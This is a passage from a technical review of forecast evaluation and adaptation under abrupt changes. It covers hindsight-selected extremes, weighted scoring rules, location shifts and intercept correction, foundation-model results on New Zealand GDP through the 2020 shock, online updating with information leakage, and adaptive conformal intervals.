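| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist performs by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Large outcomes are partly due to luck, which no forecast should include. When the outcome was 2, the perfect forecast averaged 0.67. The problem is smaller when outcomes are more predictable, and if the random part is small enough, the perfect forecaster in the simulation performs best both overall and on the largest outcomes.

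The same reversal occurred with real forecasts of US economic growth between 1985 and 2011. Four quarters ahead, a model whose coefficients and volatility could change over time had a lower average loss than one that kept them fixed (0.329 against 0.359). When Lerch and colleagues kept only roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the fixed model appeared better (0.870 against 0.970). Someone testing how well models adapt could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from those quarters.

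### When the label becomes known

Whether the 55% coverage in the traffic study shows a fault in the model depends on when a window could be identified as a transition. If the label depends on speeds from the forecast period, as in the Highway 401 rule, even an ideal forecaster could have had coverage that low. If it depends only on speeds up to the forecast origin, such as a fall of 15 mph in the last ten minutes, an ideal forecaster would still cover 90% of outcomes, and 55% would be a serious fault. The test also measures a different ability in each case, which is anticipation if the switch comes after the forecast origin and reaction if it comes just before.

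Wide intervals cover more switches under either kind of label, so the historical baseline's better coverage does not settle the question. Wang and colleagues' broader point holds in both cases, because a user who sees only the overall averages will expect far smaller errors around a switch than actually occur.

Weather forecasters have been debating a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts for times when the weather broke local records, and concluded that the AI models were worse at predicting such extremes. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average will underestimate records chosen in hindsight, and by more the more extreme the record.

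Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, re-examined the same three AI models. They converted every forecast into a probability distribution by the same method and scored all cases, including those without an extreme event. Two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. The comparison measures how informative the forecasts are after a correction fitted to the test data, so it does not show that users would do equally well with the raw forecasts.

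Newer AI models forecast probabilities directly, so they don't need this conversion. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds from earlier weather records and scores every case. In forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a 24% lower error in its probabilities of record heat than the leading European physics-based system.

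### Sorting windows by what the forecaster knew

A tester can avoid the dilemma by grouping windows according to information available at the forecast origin, such as the current speed, the hour or the number of cars on the road. The Highway 401 study also calculated how often breakdowns occurred at each traffic volume, and forecasts can be compared with these frequencies. If 20% of windows at a certain volume lead to a breakdown, the forecasts for those windows should give a breakdown a probability of about 20%.

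The forecast itself is also known at the origin. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to illustrate the difference between grouping by outcome and grouping by forecast. Among items that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast above zero was too high, so even perfect forecasts look biased. But among items with a forecast of five sales, average sales should be five if the forecasts are good.

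Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, grouped forecasts in this way when they tested a small version of the first Chronos model on five-minute traffic speeds from Seattle. Overall, the share of outcomes below each quantile was off by only about 3 percentage points on average. But in the fifth of forecasts with the lowest 90% quantiles, 29% of actual speeds were above that quantile, when 10% should have been. In the fifth with the highest 10% quantiles, 22% of speeds were below that quantile, which should also have been 10%.

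The model therefore assigned too high a probability to congestion when it forecast low speeds and to free flow when it forecast high speeds. Underestimating the chance of a switch in either direction would produce this pattern. Hindsight cannot explain it, because Decker and Tresp chose the groups without using the outcomes.

They also found large errors at particular times of day. On hourly speeds from Seattle, the small version of Moirai looked almost perfectly calibrated overall because errors in opposite directions cancelled out over the 48-hour forecast, but its coverage was wrong by up to 38 percentage points at some hours. A single correction to all the quantiles, fitted to earlier windows, made the errors at individual hours worse on later windows. Corrections that keep updating as outcomes arrive can follow changes over time, but they also need to vary by hour if the errors do.

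### Scoring every window with extra weight on congestion

Another solution is to score all the windows with a rule that gives more weight to the speeds of interest. The continuous ranked probability score extends absolute error to a whole forecast distribution:

score = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is the actual speed, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. A lower score is better, and on average no forecast scores better than the true distribution. The threshold-weighted version concentrates on speeds below 40 mph. To calculate it, the tester changes every higher speed to 40, in both the forecasts and the outcomes, and then calculates the score as usual.

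Suppose again that traffic moves at either 60 or 20 mph, and one window in ten contains a breakdown. After the change, the two possible speeds are 40 and 20 mph. A forecast that assigns probability q to a breakdown scores 20(1 − q)² if it happens and 20q² if it doesn't.

| Forecast probability of a breakdown | Average score, breakdowns only | Average score, all windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 2.0 |
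| 10% | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 18.0 |

A forecaster that always predicts a breakdown gets a perfect score when only breakdowns are counted, but forecasting the correct probability of 10% scores best over all windows. Useful information also improves the score. If traffic volume shows that half the windows have a 1% chance of a breakdown and the other half a 19% chance, a forecaster that uses these probabilities scores 1.64.

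The tester can still see how much of the score comes from breakdowns by splitting it into two parts, each divided by the total number of cases, as Van Velthoven and colleagues do for weather records. For the 10% forecast, breakdowns contribute 1.62 and the other windows 0.18. Forecasters should be compared only on the sum of the two parts.

A threshold at 40 mph gives weight to all congested traffic, including traffic that was already congested at the forecast origin. To focus on switches, the tester can divide the windows by their speed at the origin. The score should then emphasise speeds below 40 mph in windows that start in free flow and speeds above 40 mph in windows that start in congestion. This division uses only what the forecaster knew at the origin, so it does not bring back the dilemma.

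Weighted scores are reliable only if the test contains many switches. Lerch and colleagues show that if no outcome in the test falls in the region of interest, the forecast that gives that region the least probability gets the best score. In a short test without a breakdown, a model that gives breakdowns zero probability would therefore score better than one that gives them the correct probability.

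## Economic forecasts through the pandemic shock of 2020

A national economy can go a decade or more without a large shock, so economists have few cases to study and have relied heavily on theory to explain why forecasts fail. The econometricians Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle attribute most large and lasting failures to location shifts, which are changes in a series' long-run mean that the forecasting model leaves out. Changes in a model's other coefficients usually do less harm, because the errors they cause tend to cancel out.

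Suppose that a series returns half-way to its long-run mean in each period:

next value = mean + 0.5 × (latest value − mean) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The mean then moves from 0 to 10, but the forecaster's model still has a mean of 0. On average the series climbs to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10, while each one-step forecast is half of the latest value, which is too low by 5 on average. Even when the series has settled near 10, the model forecasts a return to about 5. The average error is larger further ahead, 7.5 at two steps and 8.75 at three, because the model's forecasts fall towards 0 as the horizon grows.

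If the mean stays at 0 and the fraction carried over rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model's forecasts are too low when the series is above 0 and too high when it is below. These errors average zero, and the expected squared error rises only from 1 to 1.25, compared with 26 after the shift in the mean. When the mean is not zero, however, a change in one coefficient can itself cause a location shift. For example, an equation that adds 5 to half of the latest value has a long-run mean of 10. If the half becomes 0.8 and the 5 stays the same, the mean rises to 25.

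### Devices that remove the bias

A last-value forecast does not use a long-run mean, so it has no bias once the series settles at its new level. Its error variance is 1.33, compared with 1 for a model with the correct mean, because each forecast includes the latest disturbance in full. The old model's bias adds a quarter of the squared shift to its mean squared error. The last-value forecast is therefore more accurate in the long run after any shift of more than about 1.15 standard deviations of the disturbance.

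Intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast, works faster. The first error after the shift is 5 plus noise, so adding it corrects the next forecast for the full shift. It also adds that error's noise, which doubles the error variance to 2. Averaging the last four errors reduces the variance to 1.25, but the correction then takes four observations to reach its full size.

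Differencing means modelling the change from one period to the next instead of the level. Subtracting each period's equation from the next one cancels the mean, so the forecast change is half the latest change. In this example, differencing gives the same forecast as intercept correction with the latest error. The last-value forecast is a cruder version that always predicts no change.

| Forecast | Expected squared error at the change point | After 1 new value | After 2 | After 4 | Long run |
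|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the old mean | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Last value | 26.3 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Old model plus latest error, or differencing | 27 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Old model plus average of last four errors | 26.3 | 15.3 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

None of these methods helps at the change point. Guillaume Chevillon, whose work *postshock* summarises, found that the best strategy for forecasting several steps ahead depends on the horizon, the sample size and how recently the shift occurred.

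### How much old data to keep

The forecaster can also re-estimate the mean, which raises the question of how far back the data should go. For a series that simply scatters around its mean, the trade of bias against variance that Pesaran and Timmermann describe has an exact solution. If n observations have arrived since a shift of d standard deviations, the best number of older observations to include is

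m = n / (2nd² − 1)

Every old observation helps if 2nd² is 1 or less, where n is the number of new observations since the shift and d is the size of the shift in standard deviations. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the forecaster should keep all the old data until three new observations have arrived. The best number of old observations to keep then drops to six, and after 20 new observations it is about two. After a shift of two standard deviations, the forecaster should discard the old data as soon as the first new observation arrives.

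The forecaster knows neither the size of the shift nor its date. Casini and Perron explain that larger changes are easier to date, but that the estimated date may miss the exact observation even in a very long sample. The usual confidence intervals for the date are too narrow when the break is small. One alternative is more reliable but sometimes gives an interval as long as the whole sample. The breaks that are hardest to date are also the ones where keeping some old data harms the forecast least. Pesaran and Pick avoid choosing a single estimation window by fitting the same model to several and averaging the forecasts.

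### Nine forecasters on New Zealand's growth

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested pretrained models on four quarterly series for New Zealand from 1999 to 2024: the annual growth rates of GDP and of the primary, goods-producing and service industries. They tested three sizes each of Chronos and Moirai, along with TimeGPT, a commercial model from Nixtla. They compared these models, used zero-shot, with a forecast that repeats the last value and with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that builds forecasts from recent values, changes and errors. Each forecast was for one quarter ahead and used all the earlier data back to 1999.

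The table gives the average absolute error for GDP growth, in percentage points.

| Forecaster | Before (2017 to 2019) | Shock (2020 to 2022) | After (2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.41 | 6.42 | 0.85 |
| ARIMA | 0.39 | 6.68 | 1.66 |
| TimeGPT | 0.41 | 5.57 | 2.46 |
| Chronos, small | 0.40 | 4.70 | 0.94 |
| Chronos, base | 0.41 | 4.53 | 0.92 |
| Chronos, large | 0.33 | 6.00 | 0.87 |
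| Moirai, small | 0.26 | 2.44 | 0.52 |
| Moirai, base | 0.23 | 2.06 | 0.52 |
| Moirai, large | 0.15 | 2.54 | 0.43 |

Every forecaster's error rose to between 9 and 18 times its earlier level during the shock. Moirai had the lowest errors throughout, and the middle-sized Chronos and Moirai models did better than the largest ones during the shock. With only 12 quarters, the comparison is imprecise. No pretrained model beat the last-value forecast at the 5% significance level during the shock on any of the four series.

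Jetwiriyanon and his co-authors conclude that pretrained models recover their accuracy faster than classical ones. The 2023 and 2024 averages support this for Moirai, but Chronos did slightly worse than the last-value forecast and TimeGPT's error was almost three times as large. ARIMA matched the last-value forecast before the pandemic but had twice its error afterwards.

The growing estimation window may explain ARIMA's decline. Suppose that annual growth is usually about 1.5 points from its mean of 2.5%, and that two pandemic quarters are each 15 points from it. In a sample from 1999 to 2022, those two quarters account for about two thirds of the total squared deviation. A model fitted to all the data would then largely reflect how growth behaved in 2020 and 2021, even when used to forecast a calm quarter in 2024. A forecaster might therefore want to drop observations from the shock itself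 rather than from the regime before it.

### A dip that counts twice

An annual growth rate compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Suppose output is 100 in every quarter except one, when it falls to 88. Annual growth is −12% in that quarter, 0% in the next three and then 13.6%, because 100 is 13.6% more than 88. Annual growth therefore jumps a year after the dip, even though output is the same as in the previous quarter.

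New Zealand's figures contain such an echo. GDP in the June 2020 quarter was 12.4% lower than a year earlier, according to City AM's *New Zealand falls into worst recession on record*. A year later annual growth was 17.4%, although GDP had risen by only 2.8% since the previous quarter, as reported in RNZ's *Economy fired up by free-spending consumers and strong exports* (2021). If GDP had not grown at all in that quarter, annual growth would still have been

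1.174 / 1.028 − 1 = 14.2%

So a last-value forecast of the level of GDP, converted into annual growth, would have been wrong by about 3 points.

The same rule did much worse when applied to the growth rate itself. Annual growth was −0.9% at the end of 2020, on the first-release figures in MetaTrader's *New Zealand Gross Domestic Product (GDP) y/y*. It reached 17.4% two quarters later, then dropped to −2.2% in the September 2021 quarter, according to FRED's *Leading Indicators OECD*. The rise into the echo and the fall out of it add up to 38 points, about half of the last-value forecast's total error of 77 points over the study's 12 shock quarters. The fall was only partly mechanical, because New Zealand went into another lockdown in August 2021.

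The study's average error for 2020 to 2022 therefore reflects two different abilities. Reacting to the collapse required new information, but a forecaster could have predicted much of its echo in annual growth a year later by reversing the earlier change. A pretrained model that has seen many annual growth rates may have learned this pattern. Testing the models on quarterly growth as well, or reporting the error for each quarter, could separate the two abilities.

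The annual growth rate also spiked rather than undergoing a location shift, which is the worst case for devices that remove bias. It was −0.2% in the March 2020 quarter, −12.4% in the June quarter and 0.4% in the September quarter. For September, the last-value forecast was wrong by 12.8 points. Differencing, with half of the latest change carried over, would have forecast −18.5% and been wrong by 18.9 points. A model that returned halfway to a mean of 2.5% would have been wrong by only 5.4 points, because its old mean was still roughly correct. Jetwiriyanon and his co-authors plan to add a quarterly intercept correction in future work. It might have reduced any lasting bias in their forecasts, but it would have made the September forecast much worse.

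### Errors that look too small

The errors of the middle-sized Moirai model are surprisingly low. Over the 12 shock quarters, its average absolute error for GDP was 2.06 and its root mean square error was 2.83. Together, these two averages limit how large any single error can have been:

largest possible error = 2.06 + √(11 × (2.83² − 2.06²)) = 8.5 points

But on the first published figures, annual growth fell from −0.2% to −12.4% in the June 2020 quarter. To come within 8.5 points of that, the model had to forecast −3.9% or lower using data only up to the previous quarter. By the next release, statisticians had revised the June figure to −11.3%, which would still require a forecast of −2.8% or lower. The study used data published years later, and further revisions may have made the fall smaller. Even so, a forecast based only on past values of the series should have missed most of the collapse.

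One possible explanation is that the models had seen the period in training. All three model families came out in 2023 or 2024, and Moirai's training archive includes economic and financial series. Jetwiriyanon and his co-authors acknowledge that their series may have been in the training data, but they did not check. Even without New Zealand's GDP, an archive could contain other series that collapsed and rebounded in the same quarters. An error in the test procedure could also have given the model information about the quarter it was forecasting.

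A comparison from calmer years raises the same suspicion. For quarterly GDP growth between 2009 and early 2019, the middle-sized Moirai model had a root mean square error of 0.27, against 0.49 for the best of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's published forecasts in the comparison. The bank's models used hundreds of indicators, such as business surveys and commodity prices, while Moirai received only past growth. The comparison was uneven, though, because the bank made its forecasts in real time and Moirai worked from revised figures.

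Forecasters who knew that the government had shut businesses and closed the border predicted the collapse. Economists polled by Reuters expected GDP to fall by 12.8% in the June 2020 quarter, City AM reported, and it fell by 12.2%. The central bank had earlier forecast a fall of 14%. No model could have learned about the lockdown from past growth rates alone.

### Borrowing the size of a shock

Knowing that a shock has arrived does not tell a forecaster how large its effect will be. Donor-based forecasting estimates the effect from earlier shocks to similar series. The method in *postshock* first fits a model to each donor, with an added variable that is 1 during the donor's shock and 0 before it. The coefficient on this variable is the estimated effect of that shock. The forecaster then averages these effects and adds the result to an ordinary forecast for the target series:

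adjusted forecast = ordinary forecast + weighted average of the donors' shock effects

The donors can be weighted equally or by similarity. For similarity weighting, the software searches for the weights that make the combined donors resemble the target as closely as possible just before its shock. By default, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

One example uses the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips on 9 March 2020, when a supply shock hit the oil market after the early pandemic had reduced demand. The ordinary forecast uses the 30 trading days up to 6 March. The donors are five earlier episodes for the same company, four from 2008 and one from November 2014 involving the oil producers' group OPEC. The software compared them on share prices, oil prices, the dollar, interest rates and expected market volatility. It gave 64% of the weight to the 2014 episode and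 36% to one from September 2008.

| Forecast | Price ($) | Absolute error ($) |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 44.73 | 10.66 |
| Equal average of the five effects | 39.75 | 5.68 |
| Average weighted by similarity | 39.11 | 5.04 |
| Supply effect plus demand effect | 33.18 | 0.89 |
| 90% of that sum | 34.33 | 0.26 |
| Actual price | 34.07 | |

Averaging removed about half of the error. An average with these weights cannot exceed the largest donor effect, so it will fall short when a shock is worse than every precedent. The last two forecasts avoid this limit by treating the 2014 episode as a supply shock and the 2008 episodes as demand shocks, then adding the two effects. This makes sense if both kinds of shock hit at once, but that was the analysts' own judgement, made in hindsight. The 90% setting is arbitrary, and *postshock* presents it as a sensitivity test, not an estimate. Nobody could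 have known the exact value, 92%, in advance.

The choice of donors can matter more than the weights. A second example is a forecast of the variance of a fund of US financial shares for the day after the 2016 presidential election. In thousandths, the ordinary forecast was 0.07 and the squared return that day was 1.75. The adjusted forecast was 1.52 with one recent election and two Brexit episodes as donors, 0.23 with three earlier elections, and 0.78 with all six episodes. These are single forecasts of past events, so they illustrate the method but don't establish that it usually improves accuracy. The method's theoretical results also cover a narrower class of models than the package offers.

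New Zealand's GDP would have been harder to forecast. A donor is useful only if its own shock is already complete, and no country had completed a comparable lockdown quarter when New Zealand's began. Other countries had released their June-quarter figures by the time New Zealand published its own. Scoop's *COVID-19 Sees Record 12.2 Percent Fall In New Zealand’s Economy* lists falls of 7.0% in Australia, 11.5% in Canada and 7.9% in Japan. Their average of 8.8% would have been a much better estimate than no change, but these figures came out after the quarter had ended. The package also adds the same adjustment at every horizon, so it could not have forecast both the fall and the rebound.

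### One shock in many series

The New Zealand study tests each model on four series, but the same lockdown hit all of them. In the June 2020 quarter, services fell by 10.9%, primary industries by 8.7% and goods-producing industries by 16.3% (Lynch, 2020, *New Zealand and the recession; the key numbers*). GDP, the fourth series, is largely the sum of the other three. A model that happens to handle this particular pattern of collapse and rebound well will probably do well on all four.

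A standard formula gives the number of independent series that would be as informative as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two series in one model's advantage over another. If r is 0.8, four series provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and 100 series provide only as much as 1.25. Adding more countries or industries from the same quarters therefore measures this one shock more precisely but provides little evidence about the next one.

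A single shock can refute the claim that a model always adapts quickly, as TimeGPT's large errors in 2023 and 2024 do for this setting. A single shock can also expose practical problems, such as the effect of extreme quarters on a model refitted afterwards. But it cannot establish how a model will perform on average across shocks, because a different forecaster might do better in a longer recession or after a fall in output that never reversed. For example, the last-value forecast did badly on New Zealand's spikes but would have done well after a lasting change in growth.

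Repeated sampling from the same history does not add new shocks. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues drew 200 random periods of at least ten quarters and compared each period's variance in GDP growth with the models' errors. As variance increased, the middle-sized Moirai model's error rose about half as steeply as the largest one's, and the researchers recommend the middle-sized model for unstable times. However, the periods overlap, and those with the highest variance all include the same few pandemic quarters. The data also cover the 2008 financial crisis, and reporting results for it separately would have given the comparison a second shock.

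## Forecasters that keep updating after the change

The pretrained models in the New Zealand study took in each new quarter's data as input, but their parameters never changed. Online updating changes the parameters as well. Each time the outcome of a forecast becomes known, the model adjusts its parameters to reduce the error, and this continues for as long as the model is in use.

The simplest model has a single parameter and always forecasts that parameter's value. For this model, a gradient step on the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1 is the same as exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2. A neural network takes the same kind of step with all its parameters at once, so a high learning rate makes it react quickly but also fit noise. A network can also forget the old regime as its parameters move to fit the new one, which is a problem if the old regime comes back.

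### Separating recall from first adaptation

Pham, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this forgetting in *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting*. Their network, FSNet, adds an adapter and a memory to each layer of a convolutional network. The adapter turns a running average of recent gradients into small adjustments to the layer, and the memory stores past adjustments in 32 slots. When a fast and a slow running average of the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, the data have probably changed. The layer then retrieves the two stored adjustments that best match the current one and blends them in.

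The FSNet paper tests this on a series called S-Abrupt, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus noise. The fraction is 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps, 0.4 for the next 1,000 and 0.6 for the 1,000 after that. After step 3,000, earlier fractions return. The first 3,000 steps test how a forecaster adapts to new regimes, and the later steps can test whether it remembers old regimes. In one-step forecasts, FSNet's average squared error was 1.391 with the memory and 1.734 without it. On a version of the series with gradual changes, the memory did not help (1.760 with it, 1.734 without).

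These averages combine first appearances and returns, so they do not show that the memory helped at the returns. Pham and colleagues also plotted forecasts for the first 200 steps after a return, where the other methods forecast little more than noise around zero, but zero is a fairly good forecast for this series. If the noise has a variance of 1, always forecasting zero gives an expected squared error of 1.01, 1.19 and 1.56 in the three regimes. FSNet without its memory did worse than that even in the hardest regime, so the memory may have helped as much by limiting the damage from noisy updates as by recalling anything useful.

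The changes are also hard to detect. By Lorden's formula, a detector that allows one false alarm per 1,000 steps needs about 220 observations to detect a change from 0.4 to 0.6, more than the plotted stretch contains.

A cleaner test would use two series with the same noise that differ only in their first regime. The fractions would be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 in the first series, and 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 in the second. The fourth regime repeats an earlier one in the first series but is new in the second, and the forecaster has trained for equally long on both. A lower error just after step 3,000 in the first series would be evidence of recall.

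### Training on outcomes from the future

A one-step forecast can be checked at the next step, but a 24-step forecast can be checked in full only after 24 steps. In the usual test of online methods, which is also used in the FSNet paper, the model trains on all 24 outcomes immediately after forecasting them and then moves forward by one step. When it forecasts steps 102 to 125, it has already trained on steps 101 to 124, so only the value at step 125 has not been used in training.

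The jump from 0 to 10 at step 101 shows how much this leak can matter. Suppose a model forecasts the same value for all 24 steps and moves a fifth of the way towards the average of its latest training outcomes at each update. If it uses only outcomes available at the time, its forecast is still 0 at step 100, and it takes 23 new observations to reach 7.9. With the leak, the forecast is already 7.9 at step 100, before the jump. The leak shifts the whole response 23 steps earlier, which would look like anticipation on a chart. A paired test on the same series without the jump would expose the leak.

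*Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) noted that real outcomes may arrive a full forecast horizon late. With that delay, FSNet performed worse than a plain convolutional network on some datasets when forecasting 48 steps ahead. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) identified the problem as information leakage and redefined the task so that no model trains on values it has yet to forecast.

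In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2024) measured the effect by running the same networks under both procedures. The table gives squared errors for 24-step forecasts on two datasets: hourly readings from an electricity transformer and the electricity use of 321 customers. OneNet combines two forecasters and adjusts their weights as errors come in.

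| Network | Transformer, leaky | Transformer, correct | Electricity use, leaky | Electricity use, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.687 | 3.079 | 5.668 | 6.143 |
| OneNet | 0.532 | 2.965 | 2.074 | 9.757 |
| PatchTST | 1.664 | 2.092 | 4.085 | 4.143 |

On both datasets, OneNet performed best under the leaky procedure, but PatchTST performed best under the correct one. FSNet's error of 0.687 under the leaky procedure matches the figure in its original paper. Across all networks, datasets and horizons, errors were 107% higher on average without the leak, and the difference generally grew with the horizon.

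Zhao and Shen interpret the difference as evidence that the data change substantially over the length of a forecast. That probably explains part of it, but a leak lowers the error even when nothing changes, because the model trains on the noise in the values it is about to forecast. For the one-parameter model above, on a series with a constant mean, the leak reduces the squared error by about 7% of the noise variance. A large network can fit the noise much more closely.

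### When updating makes forecasts worse

Lau and colleagues also compared updated models with copies left unchanged after initial training. The next table shows 24-step errors on the transformer data. Plain updates happen only after the whole outcome is known. DSOF is the method Lau and colleagues propose.

| Network | No updates | Plain updates | DSOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 2.269 | 3.038 | 1.701 |
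| FSNet | 19.3 | 2.956 | 3.114 |
| PatchTST | 5.213 | 2.759 | 1.925 |

Plain updates helped the two larger networks but made DLinear, a linear model, a third worse. *Act Now* (2024) similarly warns that online updating may damage forecasts once the leak is gone. Updating can also fail without a delay. In one-step traffic forecasts, DLinear's error grew to about 10¹⁵ with plain updates, compared with 0.302 without them. A frozen copy is therefore as useful a reference here as in recovery tests, but it can make updating look better than it is. The frozen copies in this comparison learned from only the first 20% of each series and then forecast the last 75% without the retraining that most users would have done at some point.

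DSOF combines a slow and a fast way of learning. The slow one, called experience replay, stores recent forecasts whose outcomes are all known and keeps training on random samples of them. The fast one trains as soon as a new value arrives and fills in the missing outcomes with the main model's forecasts. With a horizon of four, the targets at step 101 are that step's actual value and the main model's forecasts for steps 102 to 104.

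When the series jumps from 0 to 10, those targets could be misleading. If the main model treats the first 10 as a spike, the targets are 10, 0, 0, 0, and the fast update trains the system to forecast a spike. The fast method can speed up learning about a level shift only if the main model already responds to the new value in its input.

Replay accounted for most of the average improvement. For DLinear on the transformer data, replay reduced the 24-step error by 23%, fast updates reduced it by 3%, and the two together reduced it by 25%. The results were more mixed around changes. After one shift in the transformer data, fast updates gave lower errors for about 150 steps, and replay did for the next 450. Near another sudden change, replay produced confident forecasts based on the old pattern, while fast updates adapted. But on stretches with regular cycles, fast updates made the forecasts vary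 widely for no good reason.

Lau and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they varied how often replay ran. On electricity data with three abrupt transitions, less frequent replay gave lower errors right after each transition, but the errors then stayed high for longer because the model had too little training on the new regime.

*EPOC* (2026) deals with the delay by forecasting in separate blocks of 24 steps. Each block ends before the next is forecast, so its errors can be used to correct the next forecast without leaking future data. However, a jump at the first step of a block affects all 24 forecasts before any correction is possible.

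### Adapting without waiting for outcomes

A forecaster can use the latest inputs before their outcomes are known. Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, compares the current context window with the most recent training example that has a complete outcome. It estimates how far the data have moved between the two and uses that estimate to rescale the model's parameters. It learns how to rescale them by training on artificial shifts, which Zhao and Shen create by shuffling historical data. Under the correct procedure, PROCEED reduced errors by an average of 21.9% compared with the same models without adaptation, and by 10.9% compared with earlier online methods. *Unmix Drift* (2026) extends this idea by comparing separate components of the two windows before combining them.

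PROCEED can still rely too much on recent data. Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the change in traffic from Friday to Saturday resembles the same change a week earlier more than the change from Thursday to Friday. They compared PROCEED with a linear regression fitted to only four examples, taken at weekly intervals. PROCEED was generally effective, but at two points where a familiar pattern returned, it made large errors and the regression did better. These are selected moments from one dataset, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

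DynaME looks for the strongest cycles in recent data and fits a small regression to past examples from each one. For a weekly cycle, the regression uses data from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on. If the latest forecast error is far from its running average, DynaME gives more weight to a general forecaster, since a new regime may make all the old examples irrelevant.

### Updating pretrained models

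Some future pretrained models may be available only through an online service, so users won't be able to change their weights. In *Learning the Context of Errors*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the model unchanged and correct its forecasts. Their method, ORCA, trains a small linear network to predict the model's error from the context window and the forecast. It then averages the original and corrected forecasts, giving more weight to whichever has had the smaller error recently. For example, if the recent errors are 0.4 for the original and 0.3 for the corrected version, the corrected one gets 73% of the weight. ORCA keeps the last 3,000 forecasts with complete outcomes and retrains once per horizon on a sample that favours the newest.

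Dai and colleagues tested ORCA with five pretrained models, including Chronos-2, on eight datasets. It reduced squared error by 6.3% on average and improved 36 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest improvement was 21.2% and the largest deterioration 3.3%. A version that used only past errors made the forecasts 0.7% worse on average. Intercept correction also relies on past errors, but it is meant for the period after a location shift, and an average over a whole dataset is weak evidence about that period.

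The ORCA paper leaves abrupt structural shifts to future work. Its closest result is a test of one ORCA component, a penalty for departing from the previous correction, at the points where the series moved most from one step to the next. The penalty changed the error there by less than 1% on every dataset. ORCA's design suggests that it would react slowly to a jump. With a 96-step horizon, it takes 96 steps after the jump to observe every outcome of the first forecast that falls entirely in the new regime. By then, at most 96 of the 3,000 stored examples contain any values from the new regime, although the sampling gives those examples extra weight.

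*SWIFT* is for users who have the model's weights. Before each forecast, it selects 15 stretches from the series' history that resemble the latest one, along with the five most recent examples. It uses these 20 examples and their known continuations to make 15 small updates to a set of added parameters, and then forecasts. The next forecast starts again from the original model, so errors cannot build up from one forecast to the next and the model cannot lose what it originally learned.

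Across four pretrained models and six datasets with long histories, SWIFT reduced the MASE by 6.4% and a measure of quantile error by 4.8% on average. With Chronos-2, it reduced the MASE by 6.3% on those datasets, but by only 2.1% and 1.3% on two broader sets of tasks. Most of the benefit came from recalling similar stretches. The 6.3% improvement fell to 2.1% without the similar stretches, but only to 5.1% without the recent examples.

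No experiment in the paper isolates abrupt changes, but the method should work best when an old regime returns, because the history then contains examples of what comes next. When the series jumps to a regime it has never been in, the history has no such examples. With a 24-step horizon, 24 observations must arrive after the jump before even one example has a continuation entirely in the new regime.

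SWIFT also has a safeguard that could slow its reaction. When the adapted forecast differs from the original model's by a large percentage, the safeguard moves the result back towards the original. Suppose a series jumps from near 0 to 10, and the original model still forecasts 0.1 while the adapted one correctly forecasts 10. The difference is 99 times the original forecast, so the safeguard would move the correct forecast back towards 0.1.

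### Prediction intervals after a run of misses

A forecaster can also update the width of its prediction intervals. Conformal prediction sets the width from past errors. If users accept a miss rate of 10%, the interval extends on both sides of the forecast by a distance that 90% of past errors did not exceed. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 and an accurate forecast, that distance is about 1.6. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès adjust the allowed miss rate after every outcome:

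new allowed rate = old allowed rate + step size × (target rate − miss)

Here, a miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.9 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.1.

Suppose the series jumps from 0 to 10, the forecast stays at 0, and the method takes its past errors from before the jump. None of those errors was close to 10, so new values fall outside the interval. After 11 misses, the allowed miss rate is 0.1% and the interval reaches only about as far as the largest past error, perhaps 3. The twelfth miss lowers the rate to −0.8%, which no finite interval can achieve, so the method makes the interval unbounded.

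An unbounded interval contains every outcome, so the allowed rate now rises by 0.1 points per step. After eight steps the rate is back at zero, and the interval becomes finite again but misses the next value. From then on, the method repeats a cycle of nine unbounded intervals and one finite interval that misses. Its miss rate is then exactly the intended 10%, but none of the intervals is useful.

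Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, however abruptly it changes. With these settings, the average over T steps differs from 10% by at most 0.91/(0.01 × T), or 91/T. The miss rate over 1,000 steps could be as high as 19%, and it takes 9,100 steps to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. The guarantee is consistent with a miss at every one of the first 100 steps after a jump, and it doesn't limit the width of the intervals.

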